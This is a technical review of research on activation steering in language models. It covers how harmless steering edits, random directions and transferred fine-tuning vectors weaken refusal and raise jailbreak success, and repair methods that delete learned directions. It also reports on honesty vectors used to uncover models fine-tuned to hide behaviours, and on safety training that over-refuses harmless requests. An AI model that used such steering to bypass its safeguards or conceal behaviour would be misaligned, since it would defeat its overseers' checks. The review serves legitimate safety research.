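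Venkatesh and Kurapath also show that a change of coordinates can alter the ordinary cosine between two steering vectors without altering the model's output. If you multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, a steering vector v becomes Av. For example, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.60. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 3 lowers the cosine to 0.24, and shrinking it by the same factor instead raises the cosine to 0.91. The cosine based on the inverse covariance stays the same, because the covariance changes with the coordinates. The dot product between a steering vector and a probe, the kind of quantity Ong and colleagues use, also stays the same.

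This argument is weaker for actual language models because the proof uses a simple layer without the rescaling step that most transformers have. That step depends on the activation's ordinary length, which changes under stretching but not under rotation. The ordinary inner product therefore has some basis in how these models work.

No inner product predicted side effects best in every model. Using the inverse covariance raised the explained variance from 6.1% to 21.5% in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.9% to 23.2% in Gemma 3 12B, but lowered it from 19.4% to about 16% in Qwen. You would need to measure the side effects to know which inner product to use.

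### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies include Qwen2.5 7B, so the model is not the reason their results differ. In this model, Li and colleagues could explain 85–92% of the variance in how steering changed attack success, while Ong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between the cosine and the change in refusal.

**The number of targets** doesn't explain much either. Li and colleagues examined one target, so differences in how easily behaviours change could not have added noise to their results. But when Ong and colleagues ranked the side effects on each behaviour separately, the average rank correlation between the ordinary cosine and the side effects was still only 0.14 to 0.23. For refusal, the target that both studies share, the correlation was not positive.

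The prompts could explain much of the disagreement about refusal. Li and colleagues measured attack success only on clearly harmful requests. Ong and colleagues averaged over 96 prompts, of which only 16 were borderline harmful. The others included requests like "Book me a flight", which a model has little reason to refuse with or without steering. Prompts can matter a lot, since in Qwen 3B the cosine explained 2% of the variance with one trick and 88% with the other. Repeating Ong and colleagues' study with clearly harmful requests would test this explanation. Prompts are less likely to explain the weak results on other behaviours, because differences between sets of prompts did not reproduce well in Gemma 3 4B.

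**The way researchers build the vectors** may matter too. The general method probably isn't the problem, since both studies use differences of means. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared such vectors with those from logistic regression and found average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases and 0.80 in the fourth. The choice of layer and prompts could matter more. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, Li and colleagues steered at layer 19 and Ong and colleagues at layer 13. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same two vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

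Li and colleagues also followed Arditi and colleagues in choosing the candidate refusal direction that best controlled refusal. Another experiment by Ong and colleagues suggests that a well-chosen direction can make a large difference. For each behaviour, they fitted a new readout direction to the measured side effects of other vectors, then used it to predict the side effects of a vector they had left out from the change that vector actually caused a few layers later. The rank correlation was 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.33 for ordinary probes in Gemma 3 4B. It was at most 0.23 when they shuffled the vectors' labels.

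A direction that predicts side effects therefore often exists, but it need not match the behaviour's own steering vector or a probe trained on ordinary text. This is the best-supported explanation for the weak results across the 67 behaviours. The refusal direction may have worked so well for Li and colleagues because their selection procedure happened to find such a direction.

Removing the refusal component may have had such a limited effect because, as Li and colleagues suggest, later layers recreate it from the rest of the steering vector. The forecasts by Ong and colleagues offer some indirect support. Including the matrix W raised the rank correlation by 0.05 to 0.13 compared with applying the probes directly to the steering vectors, so the layers in between matter. But replacing the predicted change with the actual one made little further difference, so most of the remaining error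 comes from the probes. A direct test would add the cleaned vectors and measure the readout along the refusal direction in every later layer.

Li and colleagues also suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, so removing one leaves the rest. The work on multiple refusal directions supports this. So does *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), which learns the safety-degrading part of each steering vector separately and finds cosine similarities of only 0.24 to 0.84 between the parts for different behaviours.

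When the cosine predicted a strong side effect and the measured effect was also among the largest tenth, the cosine got the sign right 89–95% of the time. A large cosine can therefore help predict the direction of a strong side effect, although you can't tell beforehand whether the effect will be strong. A cosine near zero is much less informative, because perpendicular vectors can still have large side effects.

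## What do edits do to alignment put in by fine-tuning?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, when developers fine-tune them on good answers or on comparisons between answers. This safety training is an edit to the weights, so anyone who steers a chat model stacks a second edit on top of it. The second edit often makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even when that edit has nothing to do with safety.

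### Why refusal is easy to disturb

Safety training seems to act mainly on how a reply begins. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply y to a request x splits into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x and the first k tokens)

According to the "shallow alignment" hypothesis, safety training mostly changes how a reply opens. A model that opens with a refusal goes on refusing, but one that opens by accepting the request continues much as it would have without safety training. Suppose an edit lowers the share of replies that open with a refusal from 98% to 90%. Harmful replies could become five times as common, even though the edit has changed little about the model.

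Refusal also depends on only a few directions. Arditi and colleagues largely disabled it by removing one direction. Later work found several, but a single vector can easily shift the readouts along them.

### Harmless edits that weaken refusal

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two edits that a developer might make for good reasons. One adds a compliance vector, built entirely from harmless requests, to make the model refuse fewer such requests. The other makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, by setting a readout to its average value on prompts that ask for JSON. Both edits worked as intended in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. In Gemma, for example, the first edit cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the rate of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

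Xiong and colleagues also tested the edits on 400 harmful requests, and both edits raised the attack success rate in all three models. The compliance edit raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3, and the JSON edit raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2. The edits made an automated attack more effective as well. In Llama 2, its success rate was 77% without an edit, 89% with the JSON edit and 95% with the compliance edit. Two other attacks also became more effective, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

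The JSON result is more surprising than the compliance result, because JSON has no obvious connection to safety. The compliance vector is the reverse of a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies, and nothing in its construction limits its effect to harmless requests.

Xiong and colleagues explain the side effect at two levels. At the token level, they compared the next-token probabilities of the edited and unedited models along 125 harmful replies written by another model. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the shallow alignment hypothesis, because the two models behave similarly once a reply has begun by accepting the request. It also suggests that a formatting edit can reduce refusals by making the model more likely to open with a bracket, and so less likely to open with a refusal.

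A linear probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by a readout w·h of the model's activations. If a steering vector overlaps with w, adding it can make later layers process a harmful request as harmless. Using a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations, Xiong and colleagues found that 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under the compliance edit, and 58% under the JSON edit. These percentages are weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances, and because they are nearly equal even though the compliance edit weakened refusal more. Measuring w·h before and after each edit would be a better test.

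Even steering a model along a random direction can weaken refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several families of open models this way, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 0% to 2–27%, depending on the model. In the paper's 2026 version, the revised range is 1–13%.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, often with a recognisable meaning. These features, including ones for "Portugal" and "brand identity", did about as much damage as random directions. Of 1,000 features, 353 made a model answer at least 5 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random directions. A feature that weakened refusal of one request usually had no such effect on another, so developers cannot simply draw up a list of features to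 avoid. When they stacked 20 random vectors that had each weakened refusal of the same request, the combination also weakened refusal of new requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction cannot explain much of this, because random directions are almost perpendicular to it. Li and colleagues did find that such overlap predicts changes in attack success. Rescaling activations could also shrink the refusal readout, but it would do so for all requests, so it doesn't explain why different vectors affect different requests.

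Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that random directions hardly changed their behaviour scores. But most of their prompts were harmless, so they could easily have missed occasional failures on harmful requests.

### Does the method of safety training matter?

Some kinds of safety training produce much stronger refusal than others. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and trained each in three ways:

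- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- the same with reasoning, in which each answer first explains why the request is safe or harmful
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers

Each cell lists the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in that order. The first two columns show attack success rates on different sets of harmful requests.

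| Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56%, 59%, 51% | 66%, 72%, 33% | 6%, 0%, 17% |
| Supervised | 48%, 44%, 35% | 34%, 31%, 7% | 60%, 36%, 62% |
| With reasoning | 45%, 39%, 37% | 7%, 8%, 4% | 43%, 1%, 24% |
| ORPO | 22%, 3%, 19% | 1%, 0%, 4% | 34%, 32%, 32% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success in every case, but it also made the models refuse about a third of the harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. In Gemma, reasoning gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods, because ORPO requires pairs of answers and so used a different training set. Its 11,179 prompts came from safety data, while four fifths of the 20,000 prompts for the other methods were ordinary harmless ones.

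The training methods also changed how the models compute refusal. Nguyen and colleagues copied the activations of individual components from one prompt to another and measured the effect on refusal. In Llama, supervised fine-tuning gave the largest role to one attention head, which worked against refusal, while training with reasoning gave it to an MLP near the end of the model. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect almost evenly over many components. The refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. A vector computed for one version of a model may therefore fit another version poorly.

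Robustness to steering depended more on the model than on the training method. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama towards refusal, its accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions collapsed.

| Training of Llama | No steering | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.5% | 16.5% | 0% |
| With reasoning | 31.5% | 24.5% | 4% |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The version trained with reasoning held up best, losing 7 points under weaker steering while the others lost 17 to 19. But guessing would score about 25% on these four-choice questions, so none of the versions had much accuracy to lose, and a score of 0% means the model no longer gave usable answers. Gemma's accuracy stayed within a 2-to-4-point range for every training method.

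Steering also strengthened refusal in some versions. It lowered attack success by 18.8 points in the Gemma model trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. These reductions came from steering the layers where harmful and harmless requests differ most. Steering the layers with the largest measured effect on refusal lowered attack success by only 5.8 and 4.6 points.

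Editing a single attention head was not a reliable alternative. In Gemma, many heads contribute about equally to refusal, and when one is edited, the others seem to compensate. Spreading refusal over many components may therefore make it harder to change with a small edit, whether that edit is harmful or helpful.

Almost all of this steering pushed the models towards refusal. The experiments do not show which kind of safety training best survives an unrelated edit, such as one for JSON. Finding out would require repeating the tests by Xiong and colleagues on models that differ only in their safety training.

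### Vectors that carry misalignment to other tasks

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that a steering vector can transfer the effect to a model that never had the bad training. Their vectors are differences of means, but they compare two models on the same prompts instead of one model on two sets of prompts:

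v = (mean activation of the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation of the original model)

The table shows the share of harmful requests in one benchmark that received a harmful and coherent reply.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
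| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models, the vector did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from. Replies produced with the vector also contained less irrelevant code. In Qwen3.5 27B, vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice had similar effects, but vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not, so the damage depends on what the fine-tuning taught and not just on disturbing the model.

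Cao and colleagues amplified the vectors, so the comparison with fine-tuning needs some care. At its original size, the vector from insecure code produced harmful replies to only 0.3% of requests in Qwen3.5 27B. So the average shift that fine-tuning causes at the edited layers is not enough to reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Fine-tuning also changes other layers, and its effect on an activation can vary with the prompt. When Cao and colleagues amplified the vector too much, the rate of harmful replies fell again, but only because the text became incoherent.

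The benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure weakened refusal. Emergent misalignment in the original sense includes harmful answers to innocent questions, and a model can give these while still refusing harmful requests. Testing the steered models on innocent questions would show whether the vectors also cause such answers.

Most of the harmful effect lies in a small subspace. When Cao and colleagues projected the vectors onto an increasing number of dimensions, the effect grew quickly up to about four dimensions and levelled off at ten.

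### Deleting one direction from a steering vector

If steering weakens refusal because part of the vector interferes with it, deleting that part should help. Li and colleagues tried deleting the component along the standard refusal direction, with limited success. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to delete. For a steering vector v and a direction r of length 1, the repaired vector is

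v* = v − (r·v)r, rescaled to the length of v

They choose r by solving a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise the loss of refusal on harmful requests

subject to (change in the intended effect) ≤ ε and (increase in false refusals) ≤ 0

The first quantity depends on a short list of tokens that typically appear in refusals, such as "cannot". If p is a token's probability in the unsteered model and q is its probability with the repaired vector, the loss is

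sum over refusal tokens of p × log(p/q)

averaged over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's replies. For example, if steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, that token adds 0.8 × log 2 = 0.55. If steering raises the probability to 0.9, the token contributes −0.09. The optimisation can therefore reward stronger refusal than the unsteered model had.

The first constraint compares the next-token probabilities under v* and v on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. The second uses the same refusal tokens on harmless requests that look dangerous. To enforce both, Li and Kasneci minimise

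safety loss + λ₁(effect change − ε) + λ₂(false refusal increase)

After each step that improves r, the method raises a multiplier λ if its constraint is violated and lowers it, though never below zero, if the constraint is met with room to spare. This automatically adjusts the balance between the three goals during training. The problem can have several local solutions, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

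They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction deleted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
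| Learned direction deleted | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Deleting the learned direction removed nearly all of the added risk in Llama and made both Qwen models safer than without steering. It also worked against three attacks not used in training. The vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly over 100% in the other two models. False refusals rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. The repair was incomplete in some cases. With the corrigibility vector at the highest strength tested, one attack on Llama still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering.

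Both constraints were necessary. In a test on Llama, dropping both raised false refusals by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. Deleting more directions helped little. For power-seeking in Qwen 7B, deleting two directions lowered attack success by 8.7 points relative to no steering, compared with 6.8 points for one, but the intended effect fell by more than half.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. But deletion can also work by adding a push towards refusal. Suppose refusal depends on the second coordinate, where v = (1, 0) is zero. Deleting the direction r = (0.8, −0.6) from v leaves (0.36, 0.48), which rescales to v* = (0.6, 0.8). This repaired vector pushes towards refusal, although v contained nothing harmful to delete. This may be why attack success fell below its starting point in the Qwen models. Comparing the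 refusal readouts under v and v* would help separate the two explanations.

The repair is also specific to one vector. Steering with the original sycophancy vector raised attack success 10.6 points above that of the unsteered model. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and deleted the average from the vector, which reduced the increase to 4.7 points. Deleting the direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model. Learning each direction took about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the smaller models.

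Stacking two repaired steering vectors can bring back part of the damage. The first repaired vector, v₁*, has no component along its deleted direction r₁, but the second, v₂*, may have one. Adding both vectors then changes the readout along r₁ by r₁·v₂*. Learning one correction for the sum would avoid this, but Li and Kasneci tested only one steering vector at a time.

### Using honesty vectors on misaligned models

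A steering vector can also counteract bad fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* extracts an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B, using 50 scenarios in which the model admits or conceals a mistake. A classifier supplies both the direction u and a boundary m between honest and dishonest readouts. The edit changes only tokens on the dishonest side, where u·h is less than m. One version sets the readout to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects the readout across the boundary, so tokens close to the boundary barely move:

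h′ = h + 2α(m − u·h)u

With α = 1 this is an exact mirror image, and larger values push further to the honest side.

The researchers then applied the direction to a copy of the model that had been made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The honesty score comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

| Model | Honesty score | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
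| Original | 56.3% | 0% |
| After bad fine-tuning | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| With readout set | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| With readout reflected | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The edits made the model more honest than it had been before the bad fine-tuning, but they removed at most about half of the misaligned replies. An honesty edit therefore adds a strong effect on one behaviour that partly offsets the damage to other behaviours, rather than reversing the fine-tuning.

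The same honesty vector also helped an AI investigator examine models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a particular behaviour. The investigator discovered the behaviour in 83–91% of cases when it could use the vector, compared with 42–44% without steering. In both experiments, the vector came from the model before fine-tuning and still worked afterwards.

How much the edit reduced reply quality depended on its version. On ordinary requests to Llama, a judge preferred the unsteered model's replies to the setting version's about 91% of the time. Many ordinary tokens fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the setting version needlessly moves them all the way to the target. With the reflecting version, the judge preferred the unsteered replies only about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

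### Fine-tuning after an edit

Fine-tuning can also come after the edits. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built two edits into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One removed or weakened the refusal direction, and the other amplified a direction for brevity. They then fine-tuned every model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used general instructions, with refusals in about 0.1% of the examples. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewarded replies that a separate model scored highly.

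| Average over five models | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Glass and colleagues measure how much of an edit survives by dividing the remaining change in behaviour by the original change. By this measure, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning but only 2% under RLHF. The brevity edit lost 27% under supervised fine-tuning and nothing under RLHF. Results differed widely between models, with Llama 3 8B keeping 56% of the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning and SOLAR 10.7B keeping none.

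These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because supervised fine-tuning also raised the unedited models' average refusal rate from 90% to 94%. Compared with those fine-tuned models, the edited models still refuse 33 points less often, which is 39% of the edit's original effect. For SOLAR, the unedited model refused 79% of requests after the same fine-tuning and the edited one refused 62%, so some of the edit survived.

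The two methods used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF is gentler in general. The difference probably arose because supervised fine-tuning gave the models complete refusals to imitate, while RLHF could reward refusals only when a model produced them, which the edited models rarely did.

Although refusal returned, the fine-tuning left the weight edit almost intact. For an edit direction d, Glass and colleagues compare the length of dᵀW, the part of a weight matrix W that writes along d, at three stages:

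recovery = (length after fine-tuning − length after edit) ÷ (length before edit − length after edit)

The average recovery was 0.4% over all runs and 1% for the refusal edit under supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the weights along d more than along random directions, but these changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the weights the edit had altered. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered their refusals in another way. This would fit the evidence that several directions control refusal.

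However, a small recovery in the weights could restore a large part of the readout. Suppose the deleted weights along d had length 1, and a component of length 0.02 responded to a feature found only in harmful requests. Restoring only that component would give a recovery of 2% and a cosine of 0.02, but would bring back the feature's whole contribution to the refusal readout. To rule this out, one could measure the readout along d on harmful requests after fine-tuning, or remove d again and see whether refusal disappears.

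### Edits that are active only during fine-tuning

Developers can apply an edit while they fine-tune a model, rather than correcting the model afterwards, to try to stop it from learning an unwanted trait from the training data. They switch the edit off when training ends.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted directions from the activations during training. If the edit removes a direction u, later layers receive Ph instead of h, where P = I − uuᵀ. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to Ph, which shows how a change in the edited activation would affect the loss. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is then

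Pg = g − (u·g)u

This has no component along u, so training does not directly push the earlier layers to change the readout along u. The readout may still change as a by-product of other learning.

Developers can use persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. They add the vector for that trait during fine-tuning. Suppose the model's readout for sycophancy is 1, and the training data favour a readout of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the readout to 3. If an edit adds 2 during training, later layers already receive a readout of 3, so training doesn't raise the model's own readout. When developers remove the edit, the readout is still 1. If the edit added 3 instead, training would lower the model's own readout to 0.

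Both arguments concern the readout at the edited layer. Training might still teach the model the unwanted trait through other directions or later layers, much as refusal may have returned by another route in the experiments by Glass and colleagues. Developers would therefore need to test for the trait itself after switching the edit off, since the readout could stay unchanged even if the model had learned the trait.

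## Which methods reduce interference, and what do they cost?

Some methods reduce interference by changing the edits' directions. Others adjust their strengths or train the whole combination, and a few limit an edit's effects on the rest of the model.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

The remedy that takes the least computation is to change the vectors before adding them. Gram–Schmidt leaves the first vector, u, unchanged, but it shortens the second, v, to about half its length when their cosine similarity c is 0.87.

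Symmetric orthogonalisation, which Bhandari and colleagues used for personality vectors, turns both vectors away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular. If the cosine between them is c = 0.87, each vector turns by about 30° and has a cosine of 0.86 with its original direction.

The table shows how much each edit raises the readout along the original u, then along the original v, when every vector has length 1.

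| Vectors | Edit for u | Edit for v |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0.87 | 0.87, 1 |
| Gram–Schmidt, keeping u | 1, 0.87 | 0, 0.49 |
| Symmetric | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.86 |
| Each with the other's direction removed | 0.49, 0 | 0, 0.49 |

Edits along perpendicular vectors can still interfere if later layers respond to the original directions. Gram–Schmidt stops the second edit from changing the first readout, but the first edit still changes the second readout. The vectors in the last row are the only pair for which neither edit changes the other's readout, and they are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.87. Raising a readout by 1 along either vector takes a shift of length 2.03.

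Gram–Schmidt suits cases where one edit matters more than the other. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines a refusal vector with a second vector that makes refusals more constructive. The second vector is the difference between average activations for refusals with and without explanations. *ALTSTEER* removes this vector's component along the refusal vector and leaves the refusal vector unchanged.

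The method also changes the two vectors' strengths as the reply grows. At token i of a reply with maximum length T, the refusal vector's starting strength is multiplied by 1 − √(i/T) and the other vector's by 1 + √(i/T). At a quarter of the maximum length, these factors are 0.5 and 1.5. The edits apply only if the prompt's activations have a positive average cosine similarity with the refusal vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the method made replies to harmful requests more constructive while preserving performance on harmless ones. The activation condition and the changing strengths may have contributed as much to this result as the orthogonalisation.

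### Setting two traits in shared coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues keep the original vectors and change how the edit measures the activation. For two traits, they write it as

h = r + z₁u + z₂v

where r is perpendicular to both vectors. The coordinates z₁ and z₂ are the same amounts that a joint projection would subtract. Setting z₁ to a target moves the activation along u and leaves z₂ unchanged, so the two edits give the same result in either order.

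The readouts still affect each other, because the readout along u is z₁ + cz₂. Suppose c = 0.87 and both coordinates start at 0. Setting z₁ to 1 and z₂ to −1 gives readouts of only 0.13 and −0.13. This shifts the activation by a length of 0.51, compared with the 3.92 needed to bring the readouts to 1 and −1. The method keeps the activation close to where it started, but the readouts change much less.

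Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat (2023). The traits included power-seeking, wealth-seeking, coordination with other AIs and myopia (a preference for short-term rewards). The model chose between two answers, one that fit the trait and one that didn't, and the trait score was the difference between the model's raw scores for the two. To measure interference, they held the first trait at a fixed strength, varied the strength of the second from −2 to 2, and took the standard deviation of the first trait's score. They then averaged this over strengths of the first trait to get a sensitivity, where lower values mean less interference.

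| Method | Power, as coordination varies | Average of overlapping pairs | Wealth, as myopia varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the vectors | 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Adding | 2.17 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Setting readouts, measured trait first | 1.49 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Setting readouts, measured trait last | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Orthogonal setting, either order | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Orthogonal setting cut the average sensitivity by 45% compared with addition. It cut the sensitivity of wealth-seeking to myopia by about 60%, even though those vectors were almost perpendicular to begin with. Correcting for overlap can't explain that improvement, which means much of the benefit must come from setting instead of adding.

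Plain setting was even less sensitive on average, at about 0.67 over the two orders, but nearly all the interference falls on whichever trait is set first. Orthogonalisation splits the interference evenly between the traits, which is useful if you need to control both.

The same nominal strength may also move the readout by different amounts under the two methods. In the basic formulas, changing the strength from −2 to 2 moves the readout twice as far with addition as with setting. The actual ratio may differ because the experiments used a range fitted to each trait. Comparing the methods at equal shifts in the readout would be fairer.

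With the second trait held at −1 or 1, moving the first from −1 to 1 changed its score by an average of 3.2 to 3.5 with orthogonal setting and 1.6 to 1.8 with addition, so setting did not simply weaken both edits. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In Qwen3 8B, orthogonal setting changed the first trait's score more than addition did when the second trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54), but less when it was at 1 (0.38 against 0.62).

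When GPT-5-mini rated Llama's written replies from 0 to 10, orthogonal setting did only slightly better than addition, with ranges of 2.2 and 3.3 compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for addition. Plain setting had almost no effect on these replies, although it had worked well on the multiple-choice questions.

### Warmth without sycophancy

A more practical test was to make the model both warmer and less sycophantic. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

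| Edit | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, by addition in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, by orthogonal setting | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Orthogonal setting recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model still ended up much colder than without any edit. Ogasawara and colleagues found hardly any training examples in the warm, non-sycophantic part of the plane, so this combination may be unfamiliar to the model. The warmth vector may also partly represent length, because the warmest answer in the training data was longer than the coldest in about 80% of cases.

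The gain from addition in the new coordinates is puzzling. Adding δ to z₁ gives

r + (z₁ + δ)u + z₂v = h + δu

which is ordinary addition of the original vector. With the same strengths, the two versions should produce identical activations and identical scores. The 12-point difference must therefore come from different strengths, or from code that does something other than what the formulas describe. Ogasawara and colleagues do not explain it.

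### Refitting each vector in sequence

Sequential Adaptive Steering trains each vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, introduced it for the Big Five personality traits. It works as follows:

1. For each trait, choose the layer where activations for high and low examples differ most relative to their spread.
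2. Train a linear classifier for the first trait, and use its weight vector as the steering vector.
3. Add that vector to some of the training activations for the next trait, at random strengths, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Train the next classifier on the mixture, and repeat with all the earlier vectors.

Random strengths matter because a fixed addition at the same layer would leave the difference between high and low examples unchanged. Random additions along u create noise in that direction, which teaches the next classifier to rely on it less. If the activations otherwise have variance 1 in every direction and the random strengths have standard deviation s, the best linear classifier for a difference of means v has weights proportional to

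v − [s²/(1 + s²)]cu

With c = 0.87 and s = 2, the cosine between the new vector and u falls to 0.33. As s grows, the result approaches that of Gram–Schmidt. Like Gram–Schmidt, the method favours the earlier vectors because it leaves them unchanged.

In the main test, Llama 3 8B was asked to describe itself with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, and GPT-4 rated each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

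| Version | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential training | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential training, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved all three traits strongly in the intended directions but raised perplexity by 46%. Separately trained vectors had little effect on the traits and nearly tripled perplexity. Sequential training with randomly chosen layers also had little effect on the traits, so choosing good layers mattered as much as refitting. Scores on TruthfulQA and a common-sense test did not change.

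These trait scores come from one-sentence self-descriptions, which may not reflect how the model behaves in conversation. Some answers also show spillover between traits. When asked whether it had few artistic interests, the steered model called itself "a total diva", which sounds more like extraversion than an answer about art. Hoppe and colleagues expect each vector's safe strength to fall as more vectors become active, which would limit how many traits can be stacked.

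### Strengths that adapt to the input

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use gates as MAT-Steer does, but they keep the steering vectors fixed and train only the strengths. At every layer, each attribute has a difference-of-means direction d of length 1 and a gate:

strength = w·h + b

h′ = h + strength₁d₁ + strength₂d₂

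The method first trains each gate alone to make the model more likely to produce example answers with its target attribute. A penalty keeps the strengths near the best constant value. The method then trains the gates together, with all the edits active, on answers that have every desired attribute. In a sequential variant, the first gate stays fixed and only the second adapts.

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair combined one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, such as being funny, formal or truthful. The composition score is a harmonic mean that includes relevance where needed. The knowledge score is average accuracy on four benchmarks, measured in two of the models.

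| Method | Composition score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | n/a | 70.7% |
| Prompting | 72.4 | n/a |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 | 41.6% |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | n/a |
| Gates trained in sequence | 78.3 | n/a |
| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 | 63.9% |

Joint training did best and lost far less knowledge than constant strengths. With three attributes, the composition score stayed at 80 or above in every model, and the knowledge score fell to 61.2%, versus 39.2% with constant strengths. The gates also worked in six languages not used in training.

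The constant strengths are a weak baseline because Gurgurov and colleagues tuned them for each attribute separately and then added the vectors at every layer. A comparison with constant strengths tuned for each pair would show how much of the advantage comes from adapting to the input. Sequential training achieved about three quarters of the gain over separate gates, so most of that gain comes from letting just one gate adjust to the other.

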